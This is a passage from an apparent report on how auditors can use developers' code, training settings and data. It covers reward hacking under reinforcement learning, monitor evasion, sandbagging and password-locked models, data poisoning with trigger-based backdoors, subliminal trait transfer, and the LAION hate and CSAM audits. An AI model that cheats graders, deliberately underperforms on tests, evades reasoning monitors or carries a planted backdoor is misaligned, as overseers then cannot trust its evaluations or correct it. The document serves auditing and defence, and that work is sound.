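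A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have had about a 1% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research notes that the affected samples fell near the end of training, where they could still have influenced behaviour, and suggests concentrating some checks there. Each environment assembles its own input for the grader, so an auditor with the code can improve on random sampling by reading at least one input from every environment, however few episodes it supplied.

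Redwood also proposes a test that needs no reading: changing only the reasoning in a finished transcript and recomputing the reward. If the score moves by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is responding to the reasoning. Redwood thinks a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a fairly reliable check before Mythos Preview. It says it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally, so these estimates are guesses, but neither test is technically difficult. According to the investor site Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1%. An auditor would need about 3,000 random samples, all clean, to confirm that with 95% confidence.

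A Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but that these errors are not the main reason. He suspects that the models sometimes think in their visible answers, which graders score, and carry the resulting habits back into their reasoning. If so, an auditor who finds that the code strips out all the reasoning before grading still could not rely on that reasoning.

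### What outsiders learned from Twitter's code

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published much of the source code that chose posts for the "For You" feed. It withheld the trained models, their training data and the code for advertisements. The release is a useful test of how much auditors can learn from code alone.

Outsiders could see how Twitter's system worked as a whole. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, predicted how the user would react to each one, and ranked them by predicted engagement, calculated as a weighted sum of those predictions. Documentation for the ranking model gave the weights, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of abuse, so a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like.

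The formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability, so the weights alone did not support the claim, made by many readers, that a reply was worth 27 likes. If the model gave a post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, the like would add 0.05 to its score and the reply 0.0675. The probabilities came from the model that Twitter had withheld, so people could not run the system to see which posts it favoured, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023).

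The code also contained labels for whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. Twitter deleted the labels and said it had used them only to collect statistics. Outsiders could check that the published ranking formula did not use the labels, but not whether staff had used the statistics to adjust the system in somebody's favour, or whether Twitter was running the published code.

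In February 2023, before Twitter had released any code, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied what its feed promoted. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they compared the posts that Twitter's system chose for volunteers with the latest posts from the accounts the volunteers followed. The system favoured emotionally charged posts and hostility towards political opponents.

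In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued more generally that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report the argument, call it unsubstantiated. The Twitter study suggests that Google had a point about performance, but outputs would not have exposed the cause of Anthropic's grading error. An auditor studying what a system does should usually run it. Code is most useful for finding out why the system behaves as it does and whether the developer built what it described.

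### Settings for data and reinforcement learning

Most hyperparameters have little to do with risk. Those that matter most affect how strongly particular data or rewards shape the model.

Source code and hyperparameters can show how many times a model was trained on each part of its data. A developer may state that medical notes make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token training mix (a token is a word or piece of a word). That is 150 billion tokens, so if the developer has only 2 billion tokens of notes, the model passes over the same text 75 times. Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text they see once, so an auditor who worked this out would test whether the model recites patients' details. Repetition can also worsen the model's overall performance. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a model's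 training data 100 times. This made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size, even though 90% of the tokens it saw were still unique.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, and some save selected data for that phase. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that adding the training problems from a school mathematics dataset in this phase raised its 8-billion-parameter model's score on related problems by 24%, but the gain for its 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. An auditor who has both the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data can see which datasets the developer used in that phase and examine them more closely.

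In reinforcement learning, the settings affect how quickly a model picks up a rare trick. Apollo Research lists several that an evaluator would need in order to interpret training transcripts, including the group size, the batch size and the clipping. In a common family of methods, the model makes a group of G attempts at each task, and training favours each attempt according to how far its reward lies above the group's average:

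advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If only one attempt in a group of G succeeds, by cheating, and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Larger groups are also more likely to include a cheating attempt. If the model tries the cheat once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including it and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. An auditor who finds large groups and a weak grader should therefore first read the transcripts of lone successes on hard tasks.

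Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 1% to beyond 1.2% in one update doesn't improve the training objective, while a token already at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) loosened the upper limit to 28% in *DAPO*, a published recipe for training reasoning models, because the tighter limit was holding back unusual but useful steps. The tighter limit presumably also holds back unusual ways of cheating, though they did not test that.

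The effect of training also depends on how the developer handles bad attempts, which the transcript doesn't show. If the developer gives a cheating attempt a low score, training makes cheating less likely. Discarding the attempt instead removes that effect and changes the average to which the rest of the group is compared.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Reinforcement learning can push a model a long way from its starting point in pursuit of reward. To restrain it, developers often subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

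expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. The setting β determines how much reward a given amount of change must earn. (In the formula from Shapira and colleagues in the first section, β stood for the strength of training, which corresponds to 1/β here.)

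If training runs to completion, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model uses a certain trick on one attempt in 1,000, and a flawed grader gives the trick a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With this same grader, the trained model would use the trick on 0.3% of attempts if β is 1, 13% if β is 0.2, and 96% if β is 0.1.

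In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model is trained on an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model's score as the true score, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained chatbots to score well on the smaller models. As the chatbots diverged further from their starting point, the smaller models' scores tended to keep rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. At a given divergence, chatbots trained with a penalty on divergence had no better true scores than those trained without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. An auditor should therefore ask for the divergence that the run actually reached as well as the penalty's strength, β.

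*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found similar rises and falls for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Chatbots trained with a low β moved further from the original model and often ended up worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that the penalty can fail when a grader makes rare but enormous errors. A model can then earn arbitrarily high reward with very little divergence while doing no better at the real task. An auditor therefore can't rely on a reasonable β if the grader occasionally gives absurdly high scores, and would need to look at the top of the reward distribution.

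Some developers have since reduced the penalty or dropped it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a β of 0.04 for its DeepSeekMath model in 2024 and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Yu and colleagues left it out, reasoning that a model learning to think at length has to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, restraint has to come from the grader, the clipping and the length of the run. The quality of the grader therefore matters more, though leaving out the penalty doesn't make a run unsafe.

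### Adding up the compute

An auditor can also use settings to check whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a standard language model, training compute is approximately

6 × parameters × tokens

because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Meta's largest Llama 3 model offers a check. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure that Meta reported.

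A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 20%, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ and the model is over it. A developer that quoted only its pretraining figure would give an accurate number and the wrong impression.

The reinforcement learning settings let the auditor check the 20% figure. Suppose the run had 10,000 steps, each with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 14,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 2.24 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the run took roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer discarded some attempts before training on them, it still used compute to generate them.

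The architecture settings matter too, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text. An auditor who put all 400 billion into the formula would get a figure ten times as high and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

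### Borrowing the developer's settings for fine-tuning tests

An ordinary test can miss a dangerous ability, because the model may refuse the task or perform below its ability. An auditor with suitable access can fine-tune the model to draw the ability out. If the ability appears, the result is clear. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, or the auditor may have trained it badly, for example with a learning rate so low that the model barely changes or so high that it loses skills it had.

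The right settings are hard to guess from outside. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, worked best with a learning rate about ten times higher than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Someone who used the ordinary rate could easily report that a model had failed to learn something it would have learned with better settings. Using the developer's settings reduces that risk.

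An auditor can also test the fine-tuning settings directly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. An auditor could lock a harmless skill in a copy of the developer's model and see whether fine-tuning with these settings recovers it. If it does not, failing to find a dangerous skill with the same method would be very little evidence that the skill is absent.

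OpenAI has published a fine-tuning test that used its advantages as the developer. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the most harm a skilled adversary could do with them. Once weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot withdraw them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training gpt-oss for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for hacking exercises.

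Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. They deserve more weight than a failed attempt by an outsider with a guessed learning rate, because OpenAI had its own training tools and knew how it had made the model. But OpenAI also had an interest in the result, and the three independent expert groups that reviewed its method did not carry out the training themselves, though they recommended changes and OpenAI adopted many of them. The study also could not cover better fine-tuning methods that might be invented later.

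For some abilities, even well-tuned training gives a misleading measure of what a model can do. Anthropic did not fine-tune Mythos Preview specifically for its tests of secret-keeping. It argues that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would teach the model to evade that monitor, so the results would overstate its natural ability. Anthropic considers training a hidden goal into the model more promising, because the secret would no longer have to appear in the prompt. It also admits that it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance on these tests.

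### Are settings informative without the experiments behind them?

A sceptic could say that a list of settings is nearly useless without the experiments that led to it. An auditor can't tell from a β of 0.01 what would have happened at 0.1, or whether the developer tried it. The same β can also have different effects at two companies, because only the ratio of reward to β affects the result of training in the formula above. A company that doubles both β and every reward will end up with the same model.

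This is a strong objection to judging a developer's choices from a bare list, but it has less force against other uses of settings. The auditor needed no experiments to calculate the compute or the 75 passes over medical notes, and she can reuse a fine-tuning recipe without knowing how the developer arrived at it. Comparing the settings of two runs can also help. If a new model cheats more than the last one, she can start by checking whether a halved β or a larger group size is the cause.

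To judge whether a choice was reasonable, she should ask for records of the alternatives the developer tried. Developers commonly try many values of a setting in small runs and compare the results. The records might show that the developer had tried a higher β, seen less cheating and slightly lower benchmark scores, and chosen the lower β. They would also show the number of runs and the test used to choose among them. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an alignment test can make the test unreliable, even if the model never trains on it. If 50 equally well-behaved versions of a model get test scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4.5 points above the true level on average, and the developer may report it in good faith.

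Anthropic tries to prevent this by using separate material for adjusting a remedy, training it and checking it. When monitoring or auditing reveals a problem, staff write a simple fixed test that recreates it and adjust the remedy against that test. The remedy's training data comes from another source, and the monitoring and auditing are reserved for a final check. With the experiment records and the code, an auditor could check whether the company followed this procedure by looking for runs that staff chose or abandoned because of a result on the reserved checks. The auditor should ask specifically for the abandoned runs, since a list of the final settings will leave them out.

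## Training data: finding harmful, hazardous and leaked content

An auditor can learn from code and settings how a developer trained a model, but she also needs to know what data the model was trained on. Even a modest training set is far too large to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 410 million web documents before a shorter final phase. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Reading those documents at ten seconds each, without a break, would take 130 years.

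### Searching without reading

A random sample lets an auditor estimate how common something is. If 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents contain medical records, roughly 3% of the whole dataset probably does. But a sample is little help with very rare items, as with the rare grading errors in the previous section. If one item in a million is illegal, the auditor would need to sample about 3 million items for a 95% chance of including at least one illegal item.

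To find rare items, an auditor has to search the whole dataset. A keyword scan takes the least computing power, but it misses slang, misspellings and any language the list doesn't cover. It also flags innocent pages, such as a hospital's advice on poisons. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, can catch a harmful passage that contains none of the listed words. But it tends to miss material unlike its examples, and someone has to choose the score above which it flags a document. Developers often save computing power by running the classifier only on documents that the keyword scan flagged, but then it can't catch anything the scan missed.

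Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. A program can check a dataset for these images by comparing hashes, but it will miss any image that nobody has listed. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, while a perceptual hash is designed to change little when an image is resized or slightly altered.

Near-duplicate search starts from one confirmed item and retrieves the items most similar to it. For text, this usually means looking for long runs of shared words. For images, a program compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what each picture shows. The search can find material that isn't on any list, but the auditor needs a confirmed example first, and someone has to remove the false matches.

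### Hateful captions in the LAION datasets

LAION is a non-profit that publishes very large open datasets of links to web images and their captions. Developers used parts of the largest, LAION-5B, to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the amount of hateful text in the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

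The researchers took 100,000 rows from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, or 3.2 million captions from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. An open-source classifier scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and a caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a difference too big to be sampling error. The larger dataset's rate may be higher because LAION had loosened its rule for how well a caption must match its image. An auditor with the data could test this explanation by examining the pairs that only the looser rule let in.

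The two rates also show the danger of extrapolating. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper on the same audit, gives the larger dataset's size as 2.32 billion pairs. Scaling up from the smaller dataset would have predicted at most 7.1 million failing captions, but the sample from the larger one implied at least 7.9 million. The prediction was too low even though LAION built both datasets from the same web crawl, so an auditor should be wary when a developer offers a clean sample of last year's data as evidence about this year's.

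These rates measure how many captions a classifier flagged, which isn't quite the same as how many were hateful. For example, a partisan headline about taxes and illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hate. The comparison between the datasets is probably more reliable than either rate, since the same classifier scored both.

LAION's own classifier for unsafe content checked only the images. Among the image-caption pairs it marked safe, about 0.24% of captions scored above 0.5 for hate, including some that described sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures.

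### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A much rarer kind of content needed a different search. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not lawfully browse for such images, so he designed a method in which he never had to view one. He described it to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

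1. He picked out the entries most likely to be illegal, using captions and LAION's own "unsafe" scores, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks perceptual hashes against known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, checked the matches and discarded false ones.
3. He used the confirmed images as starting points for a near-duplicate search. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, PhotoDNA had supplied only 27 matches. Across the project, the search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA to check.
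4. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre reviewed its top results.
5. He compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's own records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). He found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, though they may have worked when developers downloaded the images for training. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

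LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. When building it, LAION had used keywords and a classifier to filter for such material. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", which people who post abuse images are unlikely to write. He thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image by working with a child-safety organisation from the start.

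For the re-release, LAION (2024) checked its records against 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only working links to images that the lists could identify. New abuse images, or altered copies whose exact hash was not listed, could still be in the dataset.

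LAION hid the removal of the 2,236 links among roughly 65 million other removals of suspicious content, because anyone comparing the corrected dataset with the old one could otherwise have used the differences to find abuse images. The correction did not change models already trained on the old data. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new version but wanted those models withdrawn too. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of a dataset a developer used, and when.

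### Why prompting the image generator would not have been enough

Thiel could not have made this finding by querying Stable Diffusion. An image model can combine concepts, so one that learned about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography may produce abuse images without having trained on any. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the abuse images probably had some influence on the model, though not necessarily a drastic one. If the model had produced no such images, the dataset might still have contained them, because a filter might have blocked the output and a model does not store a recognisable copy of most pictures it trains on. Trying to generate abuse images as a test would also have been a crime in many countries.

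Thiel could do the audit because LAION's dataset was open. He suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, and Amazon's own checks give some support for this. In the first half of 2025 the company made about 380,000 reports to NCMEC, and Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that all of them concerned known abuse material found by scanning data for AI training. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the material before training but did not say where it came from, which may have made it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it had warned NCMEC that it would not have enough information to make reports that could be acted on. An auditor should ask for a record of where the data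 came from as well as the scan results.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

Training data also affects whether a model has dangerous abilities, because a model can hardly recall a specialised fact that was not in that data. If a developer added a large collection of virology papers to the last phase of training, an auditor has a reason to test the model more thoroughly on biology. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether removing such text leaves a model without that knowledge.

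The researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. They counted a document as suspect if it contained at least two of these terms. The stronger filter removed every suspect document, including 8.4% of the web documents. A milder filter also removed every suspect web document, but it passed suspect documents from the final phase of training to a classifier, which let about half of them through. The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

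| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with a classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous ones. Random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that second version, filtering the training data lowered the score to about chance.

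The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects, more than ten times what models with the best post-training safeguards could withstand. But the filtered models could still use the answer when it was in a passage they were given, so filtering offers much less protection if a model can search the web. The models were also small and had no chatbot training, so the results may not carry over fully to leading models.

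A 2026 study suggests that filtering works better at larger scale. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from training data. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

### What to make of a filter's miss rate

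O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter caught 98.2% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, though only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even a 1.8% miss rate can leave many hazardous documents in the training data. If the 410 million web documents included a million hazardous ones, about 18,000 would remain, and the risk would depend on whether they contained passing mentions or detailed instructions.

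The 1.8% may also be too low for ordinary web pages. Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in the test set, 9,782 were scientific papers or versions of them rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The researchers chose the other 1,027 from web pages that the keywords had already flagged, so the filter could hardly miss them. Without those pages, the catch rate was 98.0%. Neither figure is good evidence about hazardous web pages that use none of the listed terms.

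An auditor could look for hazardous documents that the filter missed by having experts read a random sample of what it kept. But if they read 3,000 documents and found none, this would show only that the rate of hazardous documents is probably below one in 1,000. The filter kept 375 million documents, so up to 375,000 hazardous ones could remain even at that rate. It would be better to also run a slower, more accurate classifier over a much larger sample, and then test the model.

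The questions for that test should come from sources that weren't used to build the filter. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that included papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. A low score might partly mean that the filter removed those papers, while the model can still output other hazardous facts that the questions don't cover.

Several leading developers have said they filter hazardous text from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Those details matter because filters vary widely. For example, changing one classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the share of final-phase documents removed from about 5% to 2%.

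### Test questions in the training data

Training data may also contain the questions or answers from a test, which is called contamination. A model can then score well because it has memorised them. This exaggerates the risk on a test of dangerous abilities and can hide a problem on a test of good behaviour.

Auditors usually check for leaked test questions with an overlap test. A program cuts each question into runs of perhaps eight or thirteen words and searches for them in the training data. If enough of a question turns up, the auditor counts it as leaked. Common phrases and famous quotations cause false alarms, and the test misses paraphrases and translations.

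Suppose a model scores 70% on a test, 20% of the questions leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right. If c is its score on the clean questions, then

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × c = 70

so c = (70 − 19) ÷ 0.8 = 63.75, or about 64%. If the overlap test had found only half of the leaked questions, the apparently clean ones would have given a score of (70 − 9.5) ÷ 0.9, or about 67%, which is still too high. The leaked questions may also have been easier to begin with. To check, the auditor can give both sets to a similar model that did not train on them.

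Leaked test questions don't always raise a model's score much. When Meta checked for overlap between Llama 3's training data and common benchmarks, it flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but estimated that this had almost no effect on the model's score. It flagged 85% of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and estimated a gain of about 14 percentage points.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. It had found that every leading model it tested, including other companies' models, could be prompted to reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for some of the tasks. But OpenAI couldn't tell from prompting how many tasks had leaked, so nobody could correct the scores as in the example above. An auditor with the training data could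 run an overlap test on all 500 tasks.

### Skewed data and copyright

An auditor can also measure who and what a dataset represents, such as the share of text in each language or the backgrounds of the people who rated a model's answers. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a dataset's biases. If a company draws its test from the same skewed source as its training data, the model may score well but work badly for people that source underrepresents. Filtering can also skew a dataset. Birhane and colleagues note that careless filtering can erase marginalised languages and identities.

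For copyright, an overlap test can show whether a particular book is in the data, and purchase or download records can show how the developer got it. Courts decide whether training on it was lawful, and they have sometimes ordered developers to let the other side inspect their data.

### Does harmful data make a harmful model?

A developer could object that harmful text in the training data need not make a model behave badly, and there is good evidence for this. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues each removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack in certain ways than models trained on the unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

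O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of propensities, such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests, which do not require precise knowledge. They think it is not true of specialised facts that appear in only a few documents. Their hypothesis fits the existing experiments and is a sensible guide for auditors, though nobody has tested it thoroughly. An auditor who finds hateful captions about a group should check how the model portrays that group before drawing conclusions about its behaviour.

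How much an auditor can infer from finding no harmful text depends on the risk she is checking for. If a thorough search turns up no text on a specialised laboratory technique, the model probably cannot explain it from memory. The absence of hacking manuals is weaker evidence that a model cannot hack, since it could work out a good deal from ordinary programming and networking texts. She can infer very little about whether a model will deceive people from finding no obvious examples of deception, especially as some dangerous training data looks harmless.

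The objection does not apply where the data is a problem in itself. Abuse images harm the people in them whether or not they affect a model's output. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, though none led to illegal material.

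## Training data whose danger does not show in its content

The searches in the previous section find text and images that are recognisably harmful. An auditor can also read a dangerous dataset and miss the danger, because the bad examples are too rare to find, because they look innocent, or because training on them has effects that nobody would guess. She therefore needs to know where the data came from and what it did to the model, as well as what it says. Each of these calls for different records:

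| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Content: what do the examples say? | The final dataset, including the prompts and system prompts as well as the replies |
| Provenance: where did they come from, and who or what produced them? | Download logs with dates, contractor accounts, a history of edits, and the version and instructions of any model that wrote the data |
| Effect: what did training on them do? | Checkpoints from before and after, test results for both, and training runs that left the data out |

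### 250 documents in a billion

An attacker who can slip text into a developer's training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. This is a form of data poisoning. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, as earlier studies had assumed. For a large model, even a share such as 0.1% is an impractical amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, including repeats and variations, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents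 into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

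Now suppose that 250 poisoned documents lie in a dataset of a billion, and an auditor reads a random million. She reads one document in 1,000, so her chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

At ten seconds per document, this would take her 116 days without a break, and she would most likely find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, she would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take nearly four years. She would also have to tell it apart from ordinary garbled text, which is common on the web. If she did recognise one, she could search the whole dataset for its trigger and might find the rest quickly.

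Casper and colleagues argue that access to training data helps auditors investigate poisoning, especially when the data comes from the internet. The calculation suggests that the data would help much more if it came with records of its origin. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. If the developer recorded when it downloaded each page, an auditor could look for pages that someone edited shortly before the download and other editors soon corrected. In fine-tuning data, the auditor could compare the contractors' examples and look for unusual phrases that recur in only one contractor's work.

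The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Making a model write gibberish is a simple attack, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean data. The researchers did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic post-training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of a different kind of poisoning depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Still, an auditor should not be reassured by the claim that "less than 0.001% of our data came from untrusted sources", because in a billion documents that could be almost 10,000.

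### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

A model can pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student often starts to prefer owls too.

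Cloud and colleagues explained this by the teacher and student's shared starting point. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. When a student with the same original weights learns to write those numbers, the changes to its weights tend to make it more like the teacher in other ways too.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a more capable teacher's answers to general instructions improved at counting letters by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different base model did not improve when trained on a teacher's answers, although it learned the task easily from direct examples.

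Later work suggests that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teachers a favourite animal and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which a student became more likely to name that animal than any of the control students, whose number sequences came from an unbiased model:

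| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models were small, and most had 160 million parameters. A few pairs with different initial weights showed much larger increases than the median, up to 61 points.

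Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is, but it does not look like merely a product of LoRA, which trains only weights added to the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at an intermediate number of added weights. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a suitable learning rate for each setting, and this peak disappeared. The fewest added weights now gave the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the fewest added weights named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights did pass on the preference when there was far more data, and Tang and colleagues also saw this in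 a small model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. One of their students mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. An auditor should therefore test a student under the system prompt from its training data. The auditor should also ask for stories and everyday advice, because Feng and colleagues found that many students named themselves as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite in other responses.

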